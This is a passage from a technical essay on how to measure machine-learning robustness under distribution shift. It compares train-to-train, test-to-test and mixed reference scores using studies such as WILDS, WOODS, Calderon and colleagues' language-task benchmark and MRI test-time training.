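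The scores can't support that conclusion on their own. If night-time photographs contain fewer visible pedestrians and bicycles, a model that answers "absent" is right more often, so its accuracy can rise even if it recognises objects less well. The result would also mean something different if a model trained only on night-time photographs scored 95 percent rather than 90 percent. Other researchers found that models did worse at night when they had to outline objects or draw boxes around them. Koh and colleagues suggest that these tasks are harder at night than recognising that a car is present, for example from its tail lights. That may be right, but it does not show whether the scores hide a drop in performance on the simpler task.

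### Seven language tasks

The largest study of both gaps is by Calderon and colleagues, who measured more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models. Their benchmark covers seven tasks:

- judging the sentiment of a review
- judging the sentiment towards a particular aspect of a product or service
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- answering questions
- writing questions
- summarising Reddit posts
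- writing titles for product reviews

Each task has five or six domains, such as books and airlines for review sentiment. Within a task, every domain has the same number of training examples, so any domain can be the source or the target. Calderon and colleagues also kept the class proportions equal, which avoids the problem of rare positives. They scored the first four tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall, and the writing tasks with a measure of how similar the model's text is to a reference text. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

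Twelve of the models are fine-tuned, meaning they continued training on labelled examples from the source domain. The other nine, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are few-shot models, which do no training on the task but receive a few solved examples from the source domain in the prompt. For them, a shift means that the examples come from a different domain than the question.

Calderon and colleagues report the shares of the four scenarios mainly in a chart. In most tasks, more than half of the shifts for fine-tuned models are Classic, with both gaps positive. Many others are Unobserved, with only the test-to-test gap positive. The Observed scenario, with only the train-to-train gap positive, is less frequent but appears in about half of the tasks. All four scenarios are common for few-shot models and for fine-tuned models that answer or write questions.

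Calderon and colleagues tested whether these shares could be due to chance. Their null hypothesis was that shifts have no effect, which would make all six possible orders of the scores SS, TT and ST equally likely. They rejected it for 13 of 14 combinations of task and model type. The exception was few-shot question answering, with a p-value of 0.004, just above their corrected threshold of 0.0036.

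This test can't separate the effect of a shift from differences in difficulty. Suppose shifts did not affect performance, all domains were equally good to train on, and some were much harder to test on than others. ST and TT would then be about equal, and which was higher would be random. The train-to-train gap would be positive for the half of shifts that go towards a harder domain. Each of the four scenarios would make up about a quarter of the shifts, and the six orders would not be equally likely. The roughly even spread among few-shot models is close to what we would expect if the domain of the examples hardly mattered.

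### When a large source drop means a harder domain

Calderon and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in each gap the in-domain difference (SS − TT) accounts for, using *R²*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The values below are averages over the fine-tuned models.

| Task | Average drop | *R²* with the train-to-train gap | *R²* with the test-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment | 22.99 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
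| Review sentiment | 3.45 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Sentence inference | 2.72 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Title writing | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Summarising | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Question writing | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

They conclude that a large source drop often comes from moving to a harder domain. Some correlation is inevitable, because SS is part of both the in-domain difference and the source drop. If SS, TT and ST varied independently with equal variance, *R²* would be 0.25 for either gap. The values in the last five rows are 0.75 or higher, well above 0.25, so their conclusion holds for those tasks.

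Harder domains do not explain most of the variation in the two sentiment tasks, which have the largest average drops and *R²* values close to 0.25. On aspect-based sentiment, fine-tuned models lose about 23 points on average. The train-to-train gap is therefore most misleading where the shift does little harm. In question writing, for example, the worst train-to-train gap averages 4.55 points across models, compared with 1.21 for the worst test-to-test gap, although the average drop is close to zero.

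In some tasks, the test-to-test gap also follows measured differences between domains more closely than the train-to-train gap does. Calderon and colleagues calculated the divergence between word frequencies in each pair of domains, which is larger when the vocabularies differ more. For fine-tuned models on review sentiment, this divergence had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the test-to-test gap and 0.43 with the train-to-train gap. The correlations were 0.38 and 0.09 for title writing, and almost equal for aspect-based sentiment. In the remaining tasks, neither correlation exceeded 0.2.

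Both gaps may be larger outside a controlled benchmark. In the main question-answering experiment, 20 percent of the questions in every domain were unanswerable. Calderon and colleagues then restored the original shares, which range from 5 to 40 percent. The average drop of RoBERTa-B, a medium-sized model, barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.71 points. But its worst train-to-train gap rose from 6.29 to 15.67 points, and its worst test-to-test gap rose from 5.03 to 24.42.

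They explain the increase by noting that unanswerable questions are harder, so scores vary more between domains. This could account for the larger train-to-train gap. But the effect of harder test questions should largely cancel out in a test-to-test gap, so something else must have widened that gap. Perhaps a model trained where nearly every question has an answer learns to answer too readily, and does badly in a domain where many questions have none.

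### Training and test tables from 2026

Any study that trains a model on each of several domains and tests it on all of them has the scores needed to calculate both gaps, even if it reports only one. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports such scores for BERT, a language model, on four text collections: IMDb film reviews, Amazon reviews, hotel reviews and tweets from Sent140. The gaps below are calculated from its F1 scores, which are averaged over eight training runs.

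| Shift | Train-to-train gap | Test-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb to Sent140 | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| Amazon to Sent140 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| Hotel to Sent140 | 27.7 | 14.0 |
| Sent140 to IMDb | 6.6 | 15.3 |
| Sent140 to Amazon | 0.5 | 11.8 |
| Sent140 to Hotel | −6.9 | 6.8 |

The train-to-train gap shows an average loss of 24 points when models move from reviews to tweets and no loss when they move from tweets to reviews. The test-to-test gap shows similar losses in both directions, about 13 and 11 points. A model trained on tweets scores 82.6 on tweets and 89.5 on hotel reviews, but a model trained on hotel reviews scores 96.3 on the same reviews. The train-to-train gap shows no loss here because tweets are harder to classify, with the lowest in-domain score of the four collections.

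The two gaps have different signs in only one of the twelve possible shifts, but their sizes differ by more than 8 points in all six shifts that involve tweets. In the other six, which are between different kinds of review, the sizes differ by 5 points or less. The average over all twelve shifts is necessarily the same for both gaps, 10.4 points.

The results are less clear for medical images. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) covers five kinds of neural network, each trained to detect glaucoma on one of three image collections and tested on all three. The table shows AUC scores. Its in-domain values for ORIGA and RIM-ONE DL are calculated from the paper's reported averages and drops.

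| Collection | In-domain AUC | Average AUC as source | Train-to-train gap as source | Average AUC as target | Test-to-test gap as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.998 | 0.681 | 0.317 | 0.688 | 0.310 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.932 | 0.676 | 0.256 | 0.709 | 0.223 |
| ORIGA | 0.808 | 0.750 | 0.058 | 0.709 | 0.099 |

The study concludes that no collection is a particularly hard target, because detectors trained elsewhere score about 0.7 on all three. But on ACRIMA, they score 0.31 lower than a detector trained on ACRIMA, which is almost perfect. On ORIGA the gap is only about 0.10, because even a detector trained on ORIGA does not do very well. A hospital with images like ACRIMA's would therefore gain much more from training its own detector than one with images like ORIGA's.

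The train-to-train gap also makes ORIGA look like the best source by a wide margin, with a drop of only 0.058, partly because its models start from a low AUC on ORIGA itself. Its models have the best average AUC on other collections, at 0.750, but they lead by only about 0.07, while ORIGA's train-to-train gap is smaller than the others by 0.2 or more. For ORIGA and RIM-ONE DL alone, the average drop over both directions is 0.133, which is also the symmetric estimate for the pair. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.053 to 0.212, so the evidence for a loss is fairly strong, but its size is uncertain.

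In speech, too, a domain can be hard to test on and still be useful training data. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) tests models that identify which language someone is speaking, on domains that include clean recordings, wind noise and WHAM background noise. Wind is the hardest of these three, even for a model trained on it. Yet a model trained on wind scores 82.6 percent on WHAM, while a model trained on WHAM scores only 61.1 percent on wind. Wind's difficulty as a test and its usefulness as training data both contribute to this difference, so it does not prove that the shift itself is more harmful in one direction. Models trained on several domains beat the in-domain model on some domains, which makes the test-to-test gap negative there.

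Few-shot models can lose their apparent robustness if the prompt is built differently. *What Transfers Under Source Shift?* (2026) tests language models that classify passages from climate disclosures, using labelled examples from one source. With random examples, there is no stable gap between scores on that source and on a second one. When an algorithm picks the examples most similar to each passage, scores on the first source improve, but the benefit mostly disappears on the second. No model received examples from the second source, so the test-to-test gap was not measured. The random-example result partly makes up for this because it suggests that the second source is not much harder. The larger gap with similar examples is therefore probably an effect of the shift.

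### How the reference changes the verdict on a model or method

Researchers often use a performance gap to decide which model is more robust. Calderon and colleagues compared the best fine-tuned model for each task with few-shot models on the same three domains, and the train-to-train and test-to-test gaps can rank these models in opposite orders.

| Task | Model | Average in-domain score | Average cross-domain score | Worst train-to-train gap | Worst test-to-test gap |
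|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Review sentiment | GPT-4 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | fine-tuned | 74.4 | 47.2 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 37.0 | 2.4 |

Each GPT model is slightly less robust than the fine-tuned model when measured by its worst train-to-train gap, but far more robust when measured by its worst test-to-test gap. The GPT models' scores differ between domains mostly because some domains are harder, and examples from the test domain would hardly have helped.

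However, a small test-to-test gap is not always a sign of a good model. On aspect-based sentiment, GPT-3.5's score drops little across domains because its in-domain score is already low. Its cross-domain score is about 5 points higher than the fine-tuned model's, but a model fine-tuned on data from the target domain would beat it by more than 20. The fine-tuned model is therefore the better choice for someone with labelled target data, and GPT-3.5 is better for someone without it. Neither gap is enough to show this without the scores.

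The train-to-train gap has another weakness when researchers compare training methods, because the method changes both the reference and the OOD score. Koh and colleagues trained their cell-image model in the ordinary way and with three methods meant to improve robustness. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the statistics of the model's internal features. Group DRO concentrates on the domain with the highest loss. IRM penalises features that would need a different classifier in each domain.

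| Method | In-domain accuracy | OOD accuracy | Train-to-train gap | Gap to the mixed-to-test reference (39.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.9 | 29.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| CORAL | 34.0 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 11.4 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 23.0 | 5.1 | 16.8 |
| IRM | 9.9 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 31.6 |

IRM ranks best by the train-to-train gap and ordinary training ranks worst, but ranking the methods by accuracy on new batches exactly reverses the order. IRM narrows the gap only because it does badly on both the training batches and the new ones. If the gap is instead measured from a fixed reference score on the test domains, a method can narrow it only by raising its OOD score.

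### A method that closes 87 to 99 percent of the gap

That safeguard weakens if researchers also apply the new method to the reference model. In *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022) studied networks that reconstruct images from magnetic resonance scans. The scanner records only some of the measurements to save time, and the network fills in the rest. They wanted a network trained on one kind of scan to work on another without training data from the new kind.

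Their method adds a second term to the training loss that penalizes mismatch between the reconstructed image and the scanner's measurements. This term can be computed without the correct image, so it can also be used on each new scan. Test-time training adjusts the network's weights to fit some of the scan's measurements and stops when the error on the rest starts to rise.

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues use the test-to-test gap because, they argue, no method can overcome the part of a drop that comes from harder images. They score networks with SSIM, which measures similarity to the true image and has a maximum of 1. To check that a single network could handle both kinds of scan, they also trained networks on mixtures of the two, and these did well on both.

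On the shift from knee to brain scans, test-time training reduced the gap for U-Net, a standard network, from 0.0666 to 0.0009, or by 98.6 percent. Across four shifts and two networks, the reduction ranged from 87.3 to 99.1 percent.

The second gap is between two networks that both use the new method, so the reference changes as well. One can instead use the published scores to calculate how close the adapted network comes to the original reference, an ordinary network trained on the new kind of scan. Values above 100 percent mean the adapted network does better than that reference.

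| Shift | U-Net, as reported | U-Net, original reference | VarNet, as reported | VarNet, original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee to brain | 98.6% | 106% | 98.8% | 95% |
| New York to Stanford knee scans | 87.4% | 119% | 87.3% | 49% |
| One type of image contrast to another | 96.3% | 108% | 92.7% | 94% |
| Fourfold to twofold acceleration | 97.4% | 128% | 99.1% | 96% |

In seven of the eight cases, the conclusion stands or becomes stronger. The exception is VarNet, the more advanced network, on the Stanford scans. The new method raised the score of the network trained in New York from 0.7062 to 0.7247, but much of the gap closed because the method also lowered the score of the reference network, trained at Stanford, from 0.7442 to 0.7295.

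The method also takes computing time, which neither calculation includes. Adapting the U-Net from knee to brain scans took about 10 minutes per image slice, compared with about 3 minutes when the network had already been trained on brain scans.

The two comparisons disagree most clearly on a fifth shift in the study. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues trained a U-Net on ordinary scans and tested it on scans from the same source that are especially hard to reconstruct, mostly because they contain finer detail. Scores fall considerably on these scans, so the train-to-train gap is large. But the test-to-test gap is almost zero, because a network trained on the hard scans scores 0.6865 on them and one trained on ordinary scans scores 0.6861. Test-time training lowered the second network's score slightly, to 0.6806. If we measured only the train-to-train gap, the method would appear to have failed,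 although the shift caused almost no loss for it to repair.

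## When is a model trained on test-domain data a misleading reference?

On the MRI scans chosen for their difficulty, the test-to-test gap was almost zero, which suggested that the shift itself did almost no harm. That conclusion is sound only if the reference model learned the test domain properly. Noisy training labels, too little training data, or settings chosen for another purpose can make the reference score too low. The score can also be too high if the model relies on signals that hold only in the test domain or was trained on examples closely related to the test examples.

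### Too little data from the test domain

None of the ten official WILDS datasets has enough test-domain data for a fair test-to-test comparison. The tumour dataset has 302,436 training images and 85,054 test images, the camera-trap dataset has 129,809 training and 42,791 test images, and the land-use dataset has 76,863 training and 22,108 test images. If Koh and colleagues had trained reference models on half of each test set and tested them on the other half, those models would have had about a seventh or a sixth as much training data as the OOD models.

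A reference model with so little data would probably score too low. Suppose a model's error rate falls by a fifth each time its training data double, and a reference model with a full-sized training set would get 10 percent of the test examples wrong. With a seventh of the data, it would get about 19 percent wrong, and the test-to-test gap would be about 9 points too small.

The comparison is impossible for the molecules in WILDS. Each domain is a scaffold, the core structure that a group of molecules shares, and every scaffold in the test set has only one molecule, so a model can't be trained and tested on different molecules from the same test domain.

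One remedy is to cut the OOD model's training set to the size of the reference model's. This makes the comparison fair, but both models are then trained on little data, and the gap may be different for the model people would actually use, which is trained on the full dataset. Koh and colleagues instead used mixed-to-test comparisons, usually replacing some training examples with test-domain examples to keep the training set the same size. For the tumour dataset, they added a slide from the test hospital without removing anything. The shares below are calculated from the dataset sizes.

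| Dataset | Test-domain data in the reference model's training set | Approximate share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | separate images from 2013 to 2018 | 50% |
| Cell images | one of the two images from each well in the test batches | 42% |
| Wheat heads | half of the images from each test session | 24% |
| Poverty | a sample of settlements from the test countries | 20% |
| Tumour slides | one of the test hospital's ten slides | under 2% |

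### Why a mixed reference can be too low

A mixed model can learn less about the test domain when less of its training data comes from there. The single tumour slide raised accuracy on the test hospital's other nine slides from 71.0 to 82.9 percent. The original model scored 93.2 percent on held-out images from its own hospitals, so the mixed reference is still about 10 points below the train-to-train one. Koh and colleagues think the mixed reference is probably an underestimate, though the test hospital's slides may be harder to classify. They cite earlier work on the same collection of slides, in which varying the stain colours of the training images closed the gap between hospitals. That would be hard to explain if the new hospitals' slides were inherently much harder.

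Training sets with the same number of examples can also differ greatly in variety. The 302,436 tumour images are small patches from only 30 slides, and patches from one slide resemble one another. Matching training sets by the number of slides would be fairer than matching them by the number of patches.

Even with plenty of test-domain data, a mixed model may do worse than one trained on the test domain alone, as the pooled models did for the protein JUND. Pooling can also introduce misleading signals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on combinations of four public chest X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. In 43 percent of settings, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both hospitals than one trained on data from a single hospital, even though adding the second hospital made the training data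 more similar to the test data.

Compton and colleagues trace the problem to image artefacts that differ between hospitals. Suppose 40 percent of X-rays show a disease at one hospital and 5 percent at another. A model trained on both can recognise the second hospital from its artefacts and predict "healthy" more often there, so it misses more of the patients who are ill. A model trained only at the second hospital cannot use this shortcut, because the artefacts are much the same for ill and healthy patients. Balancing the data helped only in some cases. The same mechanism could lower a mixed reference's performance on the test hospital alone, but the study does not show how often this happens, because it measured performance on the worst group across both hospitals.

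*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja et al., 2022), a benchmark of ten time-series datasets, trains its reference models on the full training set plus test-domain data. In one dataset, models identify what people are doing from the motion sensors in five types of phone and watch. When the Nexus 4 phone is the test domain, the reference model trains on about 50 percent more recordings than the OOD model. The extra data alone could explain why it scores 98.9 percent and the OOD model 97.9. When a Samsung watch is the test domain, the reference model has only about 3 percent more recordings. It scores 80.6 percent and the OOD model 62.2, and the true gap may be larger because the reference model saw so few recordings from the watch.

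### Signals that hold in only one domain

WOODS also includes an artificial dataset, Spurious-Fourier, for which the three kinds of reference give three different results. Each example is a half-second signal that combines a slow wave, at 2 or 4 hertz, with a fast wave, at 7 or 9 hertz, and a model has to assign it to one of two classes. The fast wave indicates the correct class 75 percent of the time in every domain. The slow wave indicates it 80 percent of the time in one training domain and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test domain. Researchers call a feature like the slow wave spurious because its relationship to the class changes across domains.

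The fast wave has a 25 percent error rate because Gagnon-Audet and colleagues added noise to the labels. When they removed this noise and the slow waves, the same type of network told the two fast waves apart perfectly, so it can detect the stable signal.

In the two training domains, following the slow wave gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. A model trained on those domains learns to follow it and scores 9.8 percent on the test domain. The first two reference scores below are what an ideal model would get, and the third is measured.

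| Reference | Signal that the reference model follows | Reference score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | slow wave | about 85 | about 75 |
| Test-to-test | slow wave, with its meaning reversed | about 90 | about 80 |
| Mixed-to-test | fast wave | 74.5 | 64.7 |

The mixed model trains on equal amounts of data from all three domains. The slow wave predicts the label correctly in only 60 percent of those examples (the average of 80, 90 and 10), so the fast wave is the better predictor.

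This result depends on the proportions of the mixture. If a share *w* of the training data comes from the test domain and the rest comes equally from the two training domains, the slow wave is right in a fraction

$$0.85(1-w) + 0.10\,w = 0.85 - 0.75\,w$$

of the examples. A model does best to follow the fast wave only while this fraction lies between 0.25 and 0.75, which means that *w* must lie between about 0.13 and 0.80. With less test-domain data, an ideal model would follow the slow wave and score 10 percent on the test domain. The OOD model scores the same, so the mixed-to-test gap would be zero despite a severe shift. With more than 80 percent, the model would learn the reversed meaning of the slow wave and score 90 percent, as in a test-to-test comparison. A mixture with as little test-domain data as the one for the tumour slides could therefore hide a shift of this kind completely.

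### Does a domain-specific signal count as attainable?

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues prefer the mixed reference because they want the gap to show how much a better method could gain. They argue that 85 percent is out of reach on the test domain, since the fast wave, the best signal that holds in every domain, is right only 75 percent of the time. They argue that a similar objection applies to the test-to-test reference. Their argument follows from their goal of finding the model with the best performance on its worst domain. A model that follows the fast wave scores 75 percent on every domain, while one that follows the slow wave, in either direction, scores 10 or 20 percent on at least one.

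Without any information about a new domain, nobody can know which label the slow wave will indicate there. But a model's users often have some information, such as a batch of unlabelled examples. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents a method that uses such a batch to exploit spurious signals. It tests the method on ColorMNIST, the image dataset on which Spurious-Fourier is modelled. The task is to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75 percent of the time, and its colour is a stronger but unstable clue.

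The method first trains a predictor that uses only the stable signal, here the shape. This predictor guesses labels for the unlabelled test images, and a second predictor learns how colour relates to the guesses. Some guesses are wrong, so the method corrects for their error rate. Let *g* be the share of images of a given colour that the guesses put in class 1, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of correct guesses in classes 0 and 1. If shape and colour are independent within each class, then

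$$\Pr(\text{class 1} \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{g + \varepsilon_0 - 1}{\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 - 1}$$

Suppose that 90 percent of red digits in the test domain belong to class 1 and that the guesses are right 75 percent of the time in each class. The guesses put 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70 percent of red digits in class 1. The formula gives (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.90, the true share. The last step combines the two predictors.

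On the test domain, ordinary training scored 27.9 percent, the stable predictor scored 70.6 percent, and the adapted model scored 88.1 percent without using any test-domain labels. A model trained on labelled test-domain data scored 89.9 percent. The test-to-test reference is therefore almost attainable on this dataset, and a reference of 75 percent would be too low.

Adaptation without labels works only if the stable signal is informative in the test domain. The guarantee also requires a large unlabelled batch and signals that are independent within each class. The gains were much smaller on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where adaptation added 2 to 3 points on each domain. On the tumour slides, all the methods in the study performed about equally well once properly tuned.

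The choice of reference therefore depends on how people will use the model. If the model has to work from the first example in an unfamiliar domain, the mixed reference in Spurious-Fourier is the right target. If users can first collect a batch of data from that domain, the test-to-test reference is more informative, even if current methods cannot match it.

However, a mixed model will not always ignore domain-specific signals. It has to in Spurious-Fourier, because nothing in an input reveals its domain. A model given the domain could use the slow wave in the right direction for each one and score 80, 90 and 90 percent on the three domains. Real images often reveal their source, as the X-ray artefacts do, so a mixed model could learn which signals to use for each hospital. Its score at a hospital would then depend partly on signals that a model without data from that hospital could not use.

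### Neighbours on both sides of the split

Examples from one domain are often related in ways that make a reference model's test too easy. This is likely true of the poverty dataset. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured wealth for rural settlements.

| Model | Tested on | Rural correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | new countries | 0.46 |
| Original model | held-out settlements in its training countries | 0.57 |
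| Mixed model | held-out settlements in the new countries | 0.60 |

The train-to-train gap is 0.11 and the mixed-to-test gap is 0.14. For both references, Koh and colleagues split the settlements within each country at random, so two nearby settlements can fall on opposite sides of the split. They also show that nearby settlements tend to be similarly wealthy. Since each satellite image covers several kilometres, the images of two close settlements can even overlap. A reference model can therefore do well partly by matching a landscape to a nearby training settlement and predicting similar wealth. The OOD model can't do this in the test countries because it has no labelled settlements there.

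Koh and colleagues consider this reasonable, arguing that memorising labelled areas becomes more useful for predicting the rest as surveys cover more of a country. That is true for a government that wants to fill the spaces between surveyed villages, but it is less relevant to the countries that need such a model most. Koh and colleagues note that seven African countries had never run a suitable survey or had gaps of more than a decade between surveys. A high score that depends on surveyed neighbours doesn't show what a better model could achieve there.

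No one has directly measured how much the neighbours contribute. Koh and colleagues report a much larger drop than the study that assembled the data, and that study kept its training and test images from covering the same areas. But it also measured its two scores in separate experiments, so the overlap may not be the only reason for the difference.

The mixed model provides weak evidence that neighbours are not the main source of the score. Its training set covered all 23 countries but only about half of the settlements in each, whereas the original model trained on about five in six of the settlements in its own countries. If neighbours were the main source, this thinner coverage should have lowered the mixed model's score. But on held-out rural settlements in the original training countries, the mixed model scored 0.61 and the original model 0.57. The difference is smaller than the variation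 between the five ways of dividing the countries, and the greater variety of countries may have helped the mixed model.

Training and test examples are even more closely related in the cell-image dataset. The biologists grew the cells in small wells, one treatment per well, and photographed two areas of each well. Both reference models train on one image from a well and are tested on the other. Most treatments appear in at most one well per batch, so a model can identify the treatment by recognising the well from an irrelevant feature, such as its lighting. The OOD model has no labelled training images from the wells it is tested on. This overlap may therefore account for some of the gap of 6.0 or 9.9 points.

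The train-to-train score of 93.2 percent for the tumour slides has a similar weakness, because the held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Koh and colleagues use these patches for validation but provide no in-distribution test set, reasoning that nobody would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

The remedy is to keep related examples on the same side when splitting a domain. For the tumour slides, Koh and colleagues moved a whole slide into training in the mixed-to-test comparison. For the camera traps, they kept each burst of photographs on one side of the split and took the in-distribution test images from different days than the training images. For the poverty data, researchers could divide each country into blocks and hold out whole blocks. If that leaves too little data, they could at least report the reference score separately for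 villages with and without a training village nearby.

### Settings chosen for another distribution

Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) also affect a reference score. Koh and colleagues wanted the highest possible OOD score, so they chose these settings using validation data from domains in neither the training set nor the test set. They used the same settings for the reference models, and acknowledge that this makes the reference scores slightly too low and the gaps slightly too small.

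"Slightly" is accurate for most of the datasets checked. Choosing the settings with validation data from the training domains raised the train-to-train reference by at most 0.6 points for camera traps, land use, product reviews and code completion, but by 5.5 points for the tumour slides.

| Validation data for the tumour model | Score on the training hospitals | Score on the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
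| the training hospitals | 98.7 | 65.8 |
| a fourth hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |

The train-to-train gap is 22.9 points if both scores come from the model tuned on the fourth hospital, and 32.9 if both come from the model tuned on the training hospitals. Taking the better score from each column gives 28.4, which is the fairest of the three estimates because each score then comes from a model tuned for its purpose. Someone with no labels from the test hospital could still tune a model on a fourth hospital, and someone building a reference model would tune it on data like its own test data.

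The same applies to a reference model trained on test-domain data. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues ran a separate search for their mixed references, trying 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated it three times. This takes more computing time, but the reference no longer depends on settings that suited a different model.

Validation data from the test domain can also distort the OOD score. On Spurious-Fourier, every method that Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tried scored about 10 percent when they chose the settings on the training domains. When they chose the settings by accuracy on the test domain, ordinary training reached only 12.1 percent, but IRM reached 58.8 and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between the training domains, reached 63.7. VREx is 64 points below the mixed reference of 74.5 when the settings are chosen on the training domains. Choosing them on the test domain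 reduces the gap to 11 points, but requires labelled data from that domain.

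## Can domain difficulty be controlled without training on the test domain?

Training a reference model on the test domain requires labelled data that researchers often lack, and scarce or noisy data can make the model's score misleading. A simulation avoids both problems because researchers know the distribution that generates the examples. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) derives an ideal "oracle" predictor from a simulated test distribution and scores it on about 65,000 examples. No other predictor with the same information can beat it. Its score still changes as the simulated shift grows, because the shift also changes how hard the task is.

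Because real data come without an oracle, researchers estimate the change in difficulty between two domains from the examples the domains share, the model's own predicted risks, or the scores of other models or of people.

### Reweighting the examples that both domains share

A model can lose accuracy simply because the test domain contains more of the examples it already found hard. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky measure how much of a drop this explains. Their method needs labelled held-out examples from the training domain and only enough labelled test-domain examples to evaluate the model, not to train one.

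Let *P* be the training distribution and *Q* the test distribution, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on examples with input *x* in each. Comparing these two losses makes sense only for inputs that occur in both domains. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution *S*, whose density is high only where both domains have many examples:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

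The rise in loss from *P* to *Q* then splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{same inputs, different labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs rare or absent in training}}$$

To estimate *S*, they train a second classifier to tell the two domains apart. When the two samples are the same size, they weight each example in proportion to the classifier's predicted probability that it came from the other domain. Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to their own domain therefore get almost no weight.

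Suppose a model sorts photographs of wheat, and the fields are either sparse or crowded.

| Field | Share of training domain | Share of test domain | Share of *S* | Error in training domain | Error in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Crowded | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 35% |

The error rate is 10 percent in the training domain and 30 percent in the test domain. Under the shared distribution, it is 17.5 percent with the training domain's errors and 22.5 percent with the test domain's. Of the 20-point rise, 15 points come from the change in inputs (7.5 between the training domain and the shared distribution, and 7.5 between the shared distribution and the test domain), and 5 come from the change in labels.

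This split does not isolate difficulty. The 15 points reflect difficulty if every model does badly on crowded fields, but a lack of training if this model does badly on them because it saw few. The 5 points may reflect a new relationship between images and labels, or just more wrong labels in the test domain. If a model trained on the test domain also had error rates of 10 and 35 percent, the test-to-test gap would be zero, but the split would be the same.

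Cai and colleagues' experiments with census data include a case of each kind. A model trained in West Virginia to predict who has a job was 70 percent accurate there and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. The part of the drop due to different labels was about 6.3 points, and the other two parts totaled about 2. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent.

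In the other experiment, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easier to predict. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points on the general population, almost entirely because of the change in inputs. Cai and colleagues then reweighted the training data to resemble the general population, and the retrained model scored 80 percent there instead of 69, a gain larger than the original drop. Attributing the drop to a harder population would have meant accepting a loss that could be repaired with the existing data.

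The method works worst when the domains share few inputs, and the split is undefined when they share none. When Cai and colleagues trained only on people aged 25 or under, the method assigned 17.2 of the 17.4 points to inputs rare or absent in training. That part doesn't separate unfamiliar inputs from hard ones, as a study of robustness needs to. Little overlap also makes the estimates unstable. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 training photographs show crowded fields and only 10 of 1,000 test photographs show sparse ones. Each type still gets half the weight in *S*, so half of the estimate for the training domain depends on 10 photographs. If the true error rate on them is 30 percent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

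Raw images from two sources may hardly overlap, since a classifier can often tell which source an image came from. Cai and colleagues therefore compare images by the model's internal features. They did this for the WILDS land-use data with an ordinary model and with DANN, which trains features to look the same in both domains.

| Part of the drop (points) | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
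| More of the hard familiar inputs | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Same inputs, different labels | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Inputs rare or absent in training | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN gave the old and new images similar features, but images with the same features now had different labels, and the total performance drop barely changed. Since each model's features determine which inputs count as the same, the split reflects the model as much as the data, and neither part measures how hard the newer images are. The method also requires a score that averages over examples, which excludes F1 and worst-group accuracy.

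### Benchmark values for clinical models

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test a risk model at a new hospital. They usually report the c-statistic, which equals AUC for a yes-or-no outcome. If all the patients have similar risks, they are hard to rank, and even a correct model gets a low c-statistic. In 2010, Vergouwe and colleagues proposed benchmark values to separate the effect of patient mix from the effect of wrong coefficients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes two such values.

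To compute the refitted c-statistic, researchers estimate the model's coefficients again on the new patients, which makes it a test-to-test reference.

The other is the model-based c-statistic, the value to expect if the model's predicted risks are correct. If patients *i* and *j* have risks $p_i$ and $p_j$, the chance that *i* falls ill and *j* does not is $p_i(1-p_j)$. The expected c-statistic is therefore

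$$\frac{\sum_{p_i > p_j} p_i (1-p_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i (1-p_j)}$$

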